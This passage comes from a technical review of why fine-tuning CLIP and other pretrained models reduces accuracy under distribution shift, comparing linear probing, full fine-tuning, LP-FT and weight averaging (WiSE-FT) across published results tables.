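| ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 49.6 | 45.0 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 59.3 | 54.4 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| ImageNet, ViT-L/14 | 71.8 | 67.4 | 68.2 | 68.6 |

Probing did worse than full fine-tuning in all six rows, even when fine-tuning started from a head of zeros. The ViT-B/16 row for ImageNet can be compared directly with Kumar and colleagues' results, because they used the same architecture and the same four shifted sets. Their probe averaged 58.1% and their fine-tuned model 48.1%. Nam and colleagues' probe was almost 4 points worse, and their fine-tuned model was over 7 points better. Nam and colleagues fine-tuned with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the lowest rate Kumar and colleagues tried on ImageNet. Gentler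 training probably explains much of the difference between the fine-tuned models, although the effect of a learning rate also depends on the optimiser and the batch size.

The DomainNet rows are hard to reconcile with feature distortion as the main cause of the loss. Probing leaves every feature unchanged, yet its accuracy was about 10 points below the zero-shot model's. Fine-tuning changed the features, but its accuracy fell less. In these experiments, most of the loss seems to come from replacing the caption vectors with a head fitted to photographs, and adapting the features recovered some of it.

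A similar reversal occurred outside CLIP. In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) also trained a MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on STL and CIFAR-10.1. Fine-tuning scored 89.6% on one test set and 85.5% on the other, while probing scored 81.9% on both. But Kumar and colleagues had found probing ahead on STL. Probing therefore often does better under large shifts, but its advantage depends on how well the experimenter trains each method.

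### Do the features move as the theory predicts?

Accuracy alone can't confirm the mechanism, since many kinds of damage could make fine-tuning lose. Kumar and colleagues therefore tested two more specific predictions.

In the linear model, fine-tuning has no stopping point that gives low error under shift. To test whether this holds in real networks, the team chose the learning rate and stopping point for fine-tuning, and the regularisation strength for probing, by accuracy on the shifted test data, which a developer would not normally have. Average shifted accuracy rose from 59.3% to 61.3% for fine-tuning and from 66.2% to 67.1% for probing, leaving a gap of 5.8 points.

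The results varied more across datasets than the averages suggest. On FMoW, fine-tuning's accuracy rose from 32.0% to 40.2%, overtaking probing's 37.1%. On STL, fine-tuning came within 0.6 points of probing. Its four ImageNet scores did not change, but the team had only three learning rates to choose from there. The test rules out late overfitting as the whole explanation, but it can't distinguish feature distortion from other harm that begins early in training.

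The other test directly measured how much fine-tuning changed the features. For each held-out image x, the team computed the Euclidean distance between its features before and after fine-tuning, ‖g_B(x) − g_B₀(x)‖, and averaged the distances over the dataset.

| Training data | Movement, in-distribution images | Movement, shifted images | Shifted as a share of in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-30 | 0.0305 | 0.0260 | 85% |
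| Living-17 | 0.0188 | 0.0167 | 89% |
| DomainNet sketches | 2.08 | 1.60 | 77% |
| FMoW, North America | 0.0487 | 0.0562 | 115% |

Four of the five training sets, including CIFAR-10, followed the prediction. FMoW was the exception, because the features of images from Africa and Europe moved further than those of North American images. Feature changes were not measured for the ImageNet models, which had two of the three largest accuracy gaps.

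The difference on Living-17 is small but well outside the margin of error, which is ±0.0001 for each figure. In the linear model, fine-tuning does not change the features of inputs perpendicular to the training data, whereas on Living-17 the features of shifted animals moved 89% as far as those of familiar ones. This is unsurprising because the shifted animals have a lot in common with the familiar ones, as polar bears do with black bears.

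A small difference in how far features move can still matter. In the theory's two-dimensional example, the training input is (1, 0) and the uncovered direction is (0, 1). The input (0.89, 0.46) lies mostly along the training direction, and its feature moves 89% as far as the training input's. The fine-tuned network outputs 0.78 for this input instead of the correct 0.90. An 11% difference in movement therefore goes with an error of about 14%. No such calculation exists for the real network, so we know from the measured distances that the pattern is present, but not whether it is large enough to cause the lost accuracy.

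The distance that features move is also an imperfect measure of distortion. If fine-tuning doubled every feature of every image, longer feature vectors would move farther, but halving the head's weights would keep the predictions exactly the same. A difference of 11% could arise this way if familiar images merely had longer vectors.

The distances also support the theory's prediction that features move less when the head needs to change little during fine-tuning. When the head was trained by linear probing before the whole network was fine-tuned, the features on Living-17 moved only 0.0011 in distribution and 0.0009 under shift, less than a tenth as far as with fine-tuning alone. The best learning rates for this two-stage method also tended to be lower, which may explain part of the reduction.

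### In CLIP, features of shifted images can move further

Nam and colleagues repeated the distance measurement on their CLIP vision transformers, which they fine-tuned from the zero-shot head. On DomainNet, the features of paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches moved further than those of the training photographs, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. On ImageNet, there was no notable difference on average. They varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the length of training tenfold.

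The two studies got opposite results on DomainNet, but Kumar and colleagues trained on sketches and Nam and colleagues on photographs. In both studies, drawings were prominent among the images whose features moved more. CLIP's features for drawings may change more easily than its features for photographs, whichever kind it trains on, but this is only a guess because the studies also used different architectures and heads.

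The result refutes the general claim that fine-tuning moves the features of familiar images further than those of shifted images. It also casts doubt on the assumption that shifted images lie in directions that the training data don't cover. If fine-tuning on photographs left those directions unchanged, the features of sketches could not have moved so far. Nam and colleagues suggest that the claim probably fails because of this assumption and the assumption that the network is linear.

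Theorem 3.3 is unaffected, because it applies only to networks that meet its conditions. A looser version of the theory could also still be true. The same head has to classify both photographs and drawings, so it can fit badly whenever fine-tuning changes their features in different ways, regardless of which group's features change more.

The starting head also matters in real networks. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet twice with the same settings. Average accuracy on the five shifted sets was 45.1% when they started from a random head and 48.7% when they started from the caption vectors. On ImageNet-R the difference was 10.3 points. In Nam and colleagues' experiments, the zero-shot head was better than a head of zeros in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.5 points.

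These gains fit the theory, but they may also come from information about drawings in the caption vectors. A good head did not prevent the loss here either. The zero-shot model of Mao and colleagues averaged 53.5%, and fine-tuning from its own head lowered that average by 4.8 points.

### How much the features change does not predict the harm

Trivedi and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how much fine-tuning changes a network's features. CKA compares which images have similar features in each of two networks, and it equals 1 when the patterns of similarity are identical. Unlike Euclidean distance, it doesn't change if all features grow by the same factor. The table shows the CKA between the pretrained and the fine-tuned network on in-distribution images, along with accuracies in percent.

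| Training data | CKA after fine-tuning | In distribution: fine-tuning | In distribution: probing | Shifted: fine-tuning | Shifted: probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (two shifted sets) | 0.68 | 95.4 | 91.4 | 89.6 and 85.5 | 81.9 and 81.9 |
| DomainNet sketches | 0.61 | 76.1 | 89.1 | 45.2 | 80.1 |
| Living-17 | 0.78 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 71.7 | 81.2 |

Fine-tuning changed the features by similar amounts on CIFAR-10 and DomainNet, but it beat probing on both shifted sets for CIFAR-10 and lost by 35 points on DomainNet. The features changed least on Living-17, where fine-tuning still lost by almost 10 points. CIFAR-10's small images differ from the ImageNet pictures used in pretraining, so the network probably needed new features for them. Living-17 is a subset of ImageNet, so the pretrained features needed little adjustment.

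*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) draws a related conclusion from CLIP models. It argues that the distance between two models' weights, features or class scores is an imperfect proxy for the difference between the functions they compute, and that keeping this distance small is not enough for robustness. A better explanation therefore has to specify which changes reduce robustness, and researchers have proposed several candidates.

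### A weaker link between images and text

Nam and colleagues propose that fine-tuning disturbs the match between image and text vectors that CLIP's pretraining established. To measure the disturbance, they define the energy of an image x and a text t as the negative inner product of their vectors:

E(x, t) = −⟨g(x), h(t)⟩.

The energy gap is the average squared change in this quantity,

average over x and t of (E_after(x, t) − E_before(x, t))².

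The texts are 10,000 strings of eight random tokens (words or pieces of words), so they do not favour any particular classes. Nam and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with six methods that keep the model close to its zero-shot version. They measured robustness as accuracy on shifted data divided by in-distribution accuracy. On both DomainNet and ImageNet, larger energy gaps clearly correlated with lower robustness.

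The energy gap is closely related to feature distance. The text encoder stays fixed, so the change in energy is, apart from its sign,

⟨g_after(x) − g_before(x), h(t)⟩.

The energy gap measures how far an image's features move, counting only movement in directions along which text vectors lie. Suppose that features have two coordinates and every text vector is (1, 0). Moving an image's features by (0, 0.5) leaves the energy gap at zero, while moving them the same Euclidean distance by (0.5, 0) produces a gap of 0.25. The account therefore refines the idea of feature distortion by counting only movement in directions that have meaning in CLIP's text space.

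The correlation is weak evidence of a cause. All six comparison methods pull the model towards the zero-shot model, which is the most robust relative to its in-distribution accuracy. Many measures of distance from the zero-shot model would therefore probably correlate with robustness across these methods. It is also not obvious why a weaker link to the text encoder should hurt a fine-tuned classifier, since the classifier no longer uses that encoder and its head can adjust along with the features.

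In a more specific version of this account, Mao and colleagues suggest that CLIP is robust because its features encode an image's context, such as its style, background or viewpoint, and that fine-tuning on class labels erases this information. They tested this on PACS, a dataset of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, using CLIP's text encoder to produce a caption vector for each style. Zero-shot CLIP identified the style of 82.5% of the images. After fine-tuning on class labels, it identified 26.7%, close to the about 25% expected from guessing.

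This large drop could mean that the features no longer contain the style, or that they contain it in a form that cannot be detected with the old caption vectors. Training a new linear classifier to recognise style from the fine-tuned features would distinguish these possibilities. Losing style information need not be harmful, since a classifier that represented a lemon identically in every style would fail this test of style recognition and be perfectly robust to changes of style.

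Mao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with a penalty for changing its answers about an image's context. Nam and colleagues kept the same loss function but replaced the context captions with random text, and accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 43.7% to 48.4%. Preserving context is therefore not uniquely important, since preserving how CLIP relates images to text in general worked better.

Some evidence also suggests that the link can weaken without a loss of visual information. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) followed CLIP-style models through training. In one run they examined closely, a model trained on photographs of 200 bird species had to match photographs of 348 other species to written descriptions that didn't name the species. Its score peaked around epoch 20 and then declined.

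During the decline, the photographs' vectors moved closer to the correct description but even closer to a competing wrong one. Comparisons among the images alone still separated the species about as well as before, so the information was apparently still in the image features but had become harder to reach through text. A control run with a frozen text encoder did not show the same geometric pattern, so performance can also decline in other ways. The test also used new species rather than familiar classes in a new style, so it is indirect evidence about accuracy under distribution shift.

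Across a wider set of 78 cases, Onda and colleagues compared how far the weights moved after performance peaked with how much it then fell. The correlation was 0.50 for matching descriptions and 0.73 for matching species names. Movement before the peak was not consistently related to how much the model improved. The same amount of movement can evidently accompany useful learning early in training and a loss later.

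### Reliance on shortcuts

Trivedi and colleagues attribute part of the problem to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on simple features even when more complex ones would be more reliable. For example, a network might learn to recognise cows by their green backgrounds and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

In a controlled test, each CIFAR-10 picture was joined to a handwritten digit. Birds, for example, usually came with a 2. The picture determined the correct label, and the digit matched that label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training examples. At test time, digits and pictures were paired at random, so a network that relied only on the digit would do no better than chance. The CIFAR-10 pictures were also replaced with ones from STL to add an ordinary distribution shift. Probing, full fine-tuning and the two-stage combination were all susceptible to the digit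 shortcut.

Simplicity bias can therefore explain why probing loses accuracy too, which feature distortion cannot. A new head can put too much weight on a simple feature that works on ImageNet's photographs, even if the feature extractor still provides better ones. The two explanations are compatible, and Trivedi and colleagues present theirs as a complement to feature distortion.

The evidence from ordinary images is less convincing. On DomainNet, the fine-tuned network reached high training accuracy but only 76.1% on held-out sketches. This gap suggests that the network overfitted its small training set. The researchers interpret it as a possible sign of shortcuts, but a shortcut shared by all the sketches would also work on the held-out ones.

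### What distinguishes the features of robust models

Instead of starting from a theory, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, compared the features of 39 models with different levels of robustness. They found that many robust zero-shot models have outlier features, meaning that a few numbers in the feature vector are far larger than the rest. They measured this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised features:

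kurtosis = (1/d) Σᵢ ((hᵢ − μ) / σ)⁴,

where h₁, …, h_d are the features of one image, μ is their mean and σ their standard deviation. Normally distributed features score about 3, and a vector of 512 features with a single nonzero entry scores 510. Many robust CLIP models scored far above 3. Fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered the score, and the non-robust models were all near 3.

Kurtosis can be measured without shifted test data, so it could serve as a rough warning sign. But outlier features do not seem to make a model robust. Fine-tuned CLIP models lost them but kept significant effective robustness. Crabbé and colleagues suspect that large and varied training data produce both outlier features and robustness, in which case the two could appear together without either causing the other.

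They also used images labelled with 1,197 concepts to identify which visual concepts the features encode. In two of OpenAI's zero-shot vision transformers, the direction that most influenced the classifier responded to textures such as "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". After fine-tuning, the most influential directions responded to more concrete things, such as a tennis court or a martial arts gym. Depending on the architecture, zero-shot models also encoded 77 to 105 concepts that neither the fine-tuned nor the ImageNet-trained models did.

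A drop in the number of concepts a model encodes does not seem to explain lost robustness. Some CLIP models trained only on ImageNet pictures and their captions encoded about as many concepts as robust models but were not robust. Crabbé and colleagues concluded that training on language enriches the features with concepts, but that the number of concepts does not indicate robustness.

### Where in the network the change occurs

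Crabbé and colleagues found that robust and less robust models differed most consistently in the last layer of the image encoder. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) trained linear probes on the frozen layers of vision transformers. When the new task's images differed from the pretraining images, the final layers became less useful, while intermediate layers held up better. Ordinary linear probing may therefore lose some of its accuracy under shift because it reads the final layer.

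In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) studied how fine-tuning changes attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different parts of an image. Xia fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 on satellite images or pet photographs in 80 runs, half with full fine-tuning and half with LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change. With full fine-tuning on pets at the highest learning rate, attention in the last of the 12 layers became much narrower. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads over the image, fell by 20%. Attention in earlier layers changed less.

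Runs that kept broader attention also kept more zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, an unrelated set of 100 classes. The correlation was 0.90 for pets and 0.61 for satellite images. But learning rate and training method affected both attention and accuracy, so narrower attention may only be a sign of heavier training. Xia therefore treats it as a description rather than a cause.

Each layer works on the output of the one before it, so small changes in early layers can add up to a large change in the last layer's features. A large change there therefore does not mean that the last layer's weights are responsible. Finding which layers' weights lower robustness would require an intervention, such as restoring the pretrained weights one layer at a time and measuring how much accuracy on shifted data recovers.

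## Does training the final layer first prevent the loss?

If a badly aligned head causes feature distortion, training the head first and then the whole model may avoid it. This method is called linear probing then fine-tuning, or LP-FT. Practitioners had used it as a heuristic for years before Kumar and colleagues proposed it as a way to keep robustness. It had the best average accuracy on their ten distribution shifts. Results with CLIP conflict, and in one comparison LP-FT was the worst of three ways to start fine-tuning.

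### The procedure and its cost

1. Freeze the feature extractor and fit a head to the labelled training examples.
2. Copy this head into the network.
3. Unfreeze the feature extractor and train all the weights, usually with a lower learning rate than in ordinary fine-tuning.

The first step takes little compute because the features are frozen. A program can compute them once per image and then fit the head by logistic regression. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues matched the total compute of the two methods by training LP-FT for five epochs in each stage and ordinary fine-tuning for ten.

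### What the proof covers

Proposition 3.7 of Kumar and colleagues concerns the two-layer linear network from their theory, with perfect pretrained features. Fine-tuning from a random head then has a shifted error above zero at every moment of training, while LP-FT has an error of exactly zero throughout. The proof for LP-FT is short:

1. With perfect features, the correct head fits every training example exactly. The probing loss has a single minimum, so probing finds this head.
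2. The training errors are then all zero.
3. Every term in the gradients for the head and the features contains one of these errors, so both gradients are zero and no weight moves.

The proof covers only perfect features, where the fine-tuning stage of LP-FT changes nothing and the result is the same as linear probing. The proposition therefore shows that a good head can prevent damage, but not that LP-FT can do better than probing. Kumar and colleagues could not extend it to imperfect features because they had no formula for the path that training would then take.

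Probing can mislead when the features are incomplete, as in Boursier and Flammarion's network, which lacks one of the features it needs. The correct head gives each feature a weight of 1. Without the missing feature, probing fits the labels best by making the other weights too large. With unlimited data and 20 known features, all perpendicular, each weight is about 1.04. This head is the best one for the incomplete features, but it is wrong once the network has learned the missing feature. In their experiment, LP-FT delayed the distortion of the known features but did not bring the test error to zero.

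### Results on ten distribution shifts

LP-FT averaged 85.7% in distribution, compared with 85.1% for fine-tuning and 82.9% for probing. Under shift it averaged 68.9%, compared with 59.3% and 66.2%. These are the results for the tasks other than ImageNet:

| Training data and shifted test data | In distribution: fine-tuning | In distribution: probing | In distribution: LP-FT | Shifted: fine-tuning | Shifted: probing | Shifted: LP-FT |
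|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches, other styles | 84.5 | 89.4 | 91.6 | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-10, STL | 97.3 | 91.8 | 97.5 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3 | 91.8 | 97.5 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Living-17, other subtypes | 97.1 | 96.5 | 97.8 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Entity-30, other subtypes | 93.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| FMoW, other continents | 56.5 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |

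Probing alone accounts for most of LP-FT's improvement over fine-tuning under shift, adding 6.9 points on average, and the second stage adds another 2.7. On DomainNet, probing provides 24 of the 25 points. The second stage matters most on CIFAR-10, where the pretrained features need adapting to small images and LP-FT beat both probing and fine-tuning on both shifted sets.

Kumar and colleagues compared an LP-FT checkpoint and a fine-tuned checkpoint that both scored 97.2% on CIFAR-10. On STL, the LP-FT checkpoint scored 90.2% and the fine-tuned one 81.8%, so higher in-distribution accuracy does not explain LP-FT's advantage.

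The exception in distribution is FMoW, the satellite task, where LP-FT scored 4.7 points below ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because the pretrained features were poor and needed larger changes. Under shift, LP-FT scored slightly below probing with CLIP models on Living-17. The ViT-B/16 scored 81.5% after fine-tuning, 86.1% after LP-FT and 87.6% after probing.

LP-FT moved in-distribution features almost 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did on Living-17, about 30 times less on CIFAR-10, and about 1,000 times less on DomainNet. Yet it scored 2.2 points higher than probing on held-out DomainNet sketches. Either the tiny change in the features was enough to produce this gain, or the head improved in the second stage.

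Part of LP-FT's advantage may come from its lower learning rates. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues tried rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ for the second stage of LP-FT, but from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ for ordinary fine-tuning. They did not find the comparison particularly sensitive to this choice, although the learning rate mattered a great deal in Wortsman and colleagues' runs. Only ordinary fine-tuning augmented the training images with random crops and flips, but removing them lowered its accuracy.

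Training the head faster than the features is a simpler way to apply the same idea. On Living-17, using a learning rate ten times higher for the head than for the features raised ordinary fine-tuning's accuracy on shifted data from 77.7% to 80.4%, about half of LP-FT's gain.

### How a trained head reduces later feature changes

Tomihari and Sato explain the smaller movement with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one example affects the network's output for another. For small changes in the weights θ, the output changes almost in proportion to them. A training step on example xᵢ therefore changes the output for another input x by an amount that depends on

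Θ(x, xᵢ) = (∂f(x)/∂θ) (∂f(xᵢ)/∂θ)ᵀ.

This kernel is large when the two outputs depend on the weights in similar ways.

The kernel is the sum of two terms, one for each part of the network. Training the head contributes P(x, xᵢ) = (⟨g(x), g(xᵢ)⟩ + 1) I, where g gives the features and I is the identity matrix. Training the feature extractor contributes F(x, xᵢ) = V₀ K(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ, where V₀ is the starting head and K is the same kernel computed for the features alone. As in the earlier formula, the features change by η Σᵢ K V₀ᵀ δᵢ, where η is the learning rate and δᵢ is the correct label minus the predicted probabilities. The class scores change by η Σᵢ (P + F) δᵢ.

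Probing makes δᵢ smaller. In a task with three classes, an untrained head might give each class a probability of 1/3. If the first class is correct, δᵢ is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), with length 0.82. If probing raises the correct probability to 0.9 and splits the rest evenly, δᵢ becomes (0.1, −0.05, −0.05), with length 0.12. This example then changes the features about one-seventh as much.

Probing also makes the head's weights larger. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in its correct answers, and larger weights are an easy way to increase confidence. On RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, probing raised the norm of the head (the overall size of its weights) from 0.78 at random initialization to 31.0, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.78.

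When the head is large, small changes in the features are enough to alter the scores. V₀ appears twice in F but only once in the formula for the features. So if the head is 40 times larger, a learning rate 1,600 times smaller produces the same change in scores through the features, while the features move only 1/40 as far. This calculation is only a guide to real training, partly because Tomihari and Sato used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradients. On RTE, LP-FT moved the features about a sixth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did.

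They also tested the effect of head size by scaling the starting head by factors from 0.1 to 100 before full fine-tuning. On SST-5, a set of film reviews, larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes, with or without probing first. So smaller feature changes do not by themselves show that probing found a well-aligned head.

### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Larger weights in the head also make the network more confident. Class scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 67%. Multiplying the head's weights by five changes the scores to 10, 5 and 0 and raises that probability to 99%. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy does too, but the network may now be wrong far more often than its probabilities imply.

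Temperature scaling corrects this after training by dividing all the scores by one number, T. In the example, T = 5 restores the original probabilities. Developers choose T by minimising the cross-entropy loss on held-out examples. Dividing the scores by T has the same effect as shrinking the head, so a network can have a large head during training and a smaller one in use.

Tomihari and Sato measured calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual accuracy. They sorted predictions into 15 groups by confidence and compared each group's confidence with its accuracy. These are the gaps on RTE, in percentage points:

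| Method | Average gap, before scaling | Average gap, after scaling | Largest gap, before scaling | Largest gap, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 21.2 | 5.1 | 53.1 | 25.9 |
| LP-FT | 21.7 | 5.5 | 64.0 | 13.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning had almost the same average gap despite its small head, so head size can't be the only cause of overconfidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, LP-FT had a gap of 18.9 points before scaling, compared with 13.6 for ordinary fine-tuning, and scaling reduced LP-FT's gap to 2.4. Scaling hardly helped on the smallest dataset, CB, which had only 25 validation examples for choosing T.

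In these tests, the examples used to choose T came from the same source as the test examples, so the same T may not work under distribution shift. Nam and colleagues found that a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet had an average gap of 3.4 points on ImageNet and 23.4 points on ImageNet-A.

### Tests on language models

Tomihari and Sato ran their experiments on RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019. On eight standard language tasks, LP-FT beat ordinary fine-tuning on five, tied on one and lost on two. Its largest gain was 3.2 points, on CB, whose test set has 57 examples, so each example accounts for 1.8 points.

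To measure robustness, the researchers trained the model to recognise the sentiment of Amazon reviews and tested it on three other sentiment datasets. The table gives average accuracy over five runs. LoRA restricts how the weights can change.

| Method | Amazon | Dynasent | SemEval | SST-5 | Average of the three shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 49.8 |
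| Fine-tuning | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 | 56.4 |
| LP-FT | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 | 57.1 |
| LoRA | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 | 58.3 |
| Probing, then LoRA | 88.2 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 72.3 | 54.8 |

Under distribution shift, LP-FT was on average 0.7 points more accurate than fine-tuning, a small difference compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.8 to 2.7 points on the individual datasets). LoRA was less accurate on all three shifted datasets when linear probing came first.

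These results weakly support the idea that preserving features preserves robustness. LP-FT moved the features seven to ten times less than fine-tuning did on all four datasets, yet accuracy under shift hardly changed. Probing left the features unchanged and scored 6.5 points lower than fine-tuning. RoBERTa's features may have needed more adapting to this task, in which case the theory would not predict an advantage for probing.

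### Does a zero-shot head already do the job?

For CLIP, a developer can skip probing and start from the caption vectors, which form the zero-shot head. Two runs with the same ViT-B/16 architecture suggest that this helps a great deal. Kumar and colleagues' model, fine-tuned on ImageNet from a random head, scored 52.4% on ImageNet-R and 27.8% on ImageNet-A. Nam and colleagues' model, which started from the zero-shot head, scored 68.5% and 39.2%.

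The head accounts for less than a third of this difference. Nam and colleagues also fine-tuned from a head of zeros, which contains no more information about the classes than a random one, and that model scored 64.2% on ImageNet-R and 37.8% on ImageNet-A. Using the zero-shot head instead, with the rest of their recipe unchanged, added 4.3 points of the 16.1-point gap on ImageNet-R and 1.4 of the 11.4-point gap on ImageNet-A. Both groups trained for about ten epochs, but Nam and colleagues used a much lower learning rate and batches twice as large.

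Their experiment also included LP-FT, so it compares three starting heads under one recipe:

| Version of CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | Average of the four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no training | 68.2 | 62.1 | 76.3 | 52.1 | 46.7 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing only | 78.6 | 67.6 | 63.2 | 44.3 | 42.3 | 54.4 |
| Fine-tuned from a head of zeros | 83.1 | 73.1 | 64.2 | 37.8 | 47.4 | 55.6 |
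| Fine-tuned from the probed head (LP-FT) | 82.1 | 70.8 | 62.2 | 35.4 | 44.6 | 53.3 |
| Fine-tuned from the zero-shot head | 82.8 | 72.6 | 68.5 | 39.2 | 48.0 | 57.1 |

Starting from the zero-shot head worked best under distribution shift, but accuracy still fell by 7.8 points on ImageNet-R and 12.9 on ImageNet-A.

LP-FT was the least accurate of the three fine-tuned models on every test set, including ImageNet itself. It also had the lowest average accuracy under shift at all three model sizes, on both ImageNet and DomainNet, scoring 0.7 to 7.7 points below fine-tuning from zeros. Probing alone was also more accurate under shift than LP-FT.

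LP-FT did reduce how much the features moved in these runs, as the theory predicts, so its low accuracy suggests that the probed head was the problem. Nam and colleagues trained the probe on photographs, and before the second stage it was already much less accurate under shift than the zero-shot model. If the second stage changes the head little, the final model keeps the probe's faults.

Other results for the same architecture favour LP-FT. The overall average that Kumar and colleagues report implies that their LP-FT model scored about 60.6% on the four shifted ImageNet sets, against 48.1% for their fine-tuned model. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (2024) lists similar figures:

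| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 80.7 | 81.7 |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9 | 70.4 | 72.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 64.0 | 73.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3 | 45.1 | 50.3 |
| ObjectNet | 54.0 | 49.1 | 58.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.1 | 35.2 | 47.6 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 58.4 | 52.8 | 60.3 |

LP-FT beat the zero-shot model on average here, but it still lost 4.1 points on ImageNet-R and 2.5 on ImageNet-A, compared with 13.6 and 14.9 for fine-tuning alone.

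The quality of the probe may explain part of the disagreement. Kumar and colleagues' probe was more accurate under shift than Nam and colleagues', so LP-FT started from a better final layer. Kumar and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning was also less accurate, which left more room for improvement with LP-FT.

Broader tests are also mixed. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that LP-FT preserved CLIP's robustness to several visual factors and did well at out-of-distribution detection, which means identifying images that belong to none of the known classes. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) does not test LP-FT with zero-shot heads, because those heads need no training.

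*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) casts doubt on linear probing as the robust starting point. It compared seven fine-tuning strategies on six training domains. Linear probing had the lowest accuracy under shift, at 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, at 73%. Before running LP-FT on a CLIP model, a developer can compare the probe with the zero-shot model on a few shifted images. If the probe is less accurate, the caption vectors are probably the better starting head.

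## Why does averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning help?

A developer can largely avoid the trade-off between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift by averaging the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues introduced the method in 2021 as WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. If θ₀ stands for all the parameters of the zero-shot model and θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned model, the averaged model has the parameters

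θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁.

The mixing coefficient α ranges from 0, which gives the zero-shot model, to 1, which gives the fine-tuned model. With α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.20 to 0.30 becomes 0.25. The fine-tuning stays the same and the result is one network of the original size, so the method adds no computation during training or inference.

These are the results for the large CLIP model, ViT-L/14@336px, with α = 0.5:

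| Test set | Averaged model | Change from zero-shot | Change from full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.8 | +10.2 | +0.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 79.5 | +9.0 | +2.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.4 | +0.4 | +9.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 64.7 | +3.8 | +6.8 |
| ObjectNet | 71.1 | +2.0 | +7.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 79.9 | +2.2 | +14.5 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 76.9 | +3.5 | +8.3 |

The averaged model was more accurate than both the pretrained and fine-tuned models on every test set, even ImageNet, where fine-tuning trains directly for accuracy. On six other datasets, including CIFAR-10 and a set of car photographs, averaging added 0.7 to 2.8 points of in-distribution accuracy.

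Averaging restores effective robustness less fully. The averaged model has 86.8% accuracy on ImageNet, for which the trend that Andreassen and colleagues fitted predicts 77.7% on ImageNetV2. The averaged model is 1.8 points above this trend, while the zero-shot model is 5.8 points above it and the fine-tuned model is on it.

### Other models and other shifts

The same method worked for models with different pretraining. ALIGN and BASIC-L learned from captioned images, as CLIP did. The ViT-H/14 learned to classify images from JFT, which have labels rather than captions, and its zero-shot head came from matching 973 of ImageNet's classes to JFT classes. The averages in the table again use α = 0.5.

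| Model | ImageNet: fine-tuned | ImageNet: averaged | Shifted: zero-shot | Shifted: fine-tuned | Shifted: averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 58.1 | 53.8 | 63.0 |
| ALIGN | 88.2 | 86.3 | 74.6 | 75.0 | 78.4 |
| ViT-H/14 (JFT) | 85.4 | 82.9 | 65.3 | 69.8 | 72.1 |
| BASIC-L | 87.5 | 87.9 | 84.1 | 76.3 | 83.4 |

An equal mixture can reduce accuracy. It lowered the JFT model's ImageNet accuracy by 2.5 points, while α = 0.8 would have lowered it by 0.2 points and given almost the same accuracy under shift, 72.0%. For BASIC-L, the equal mixture was slightly worse under shift than the zero-shot model. A mixture with α = 0.2 matches the fine-tuned BASIC-L on ImageNet and reaches 85.0% under shift.

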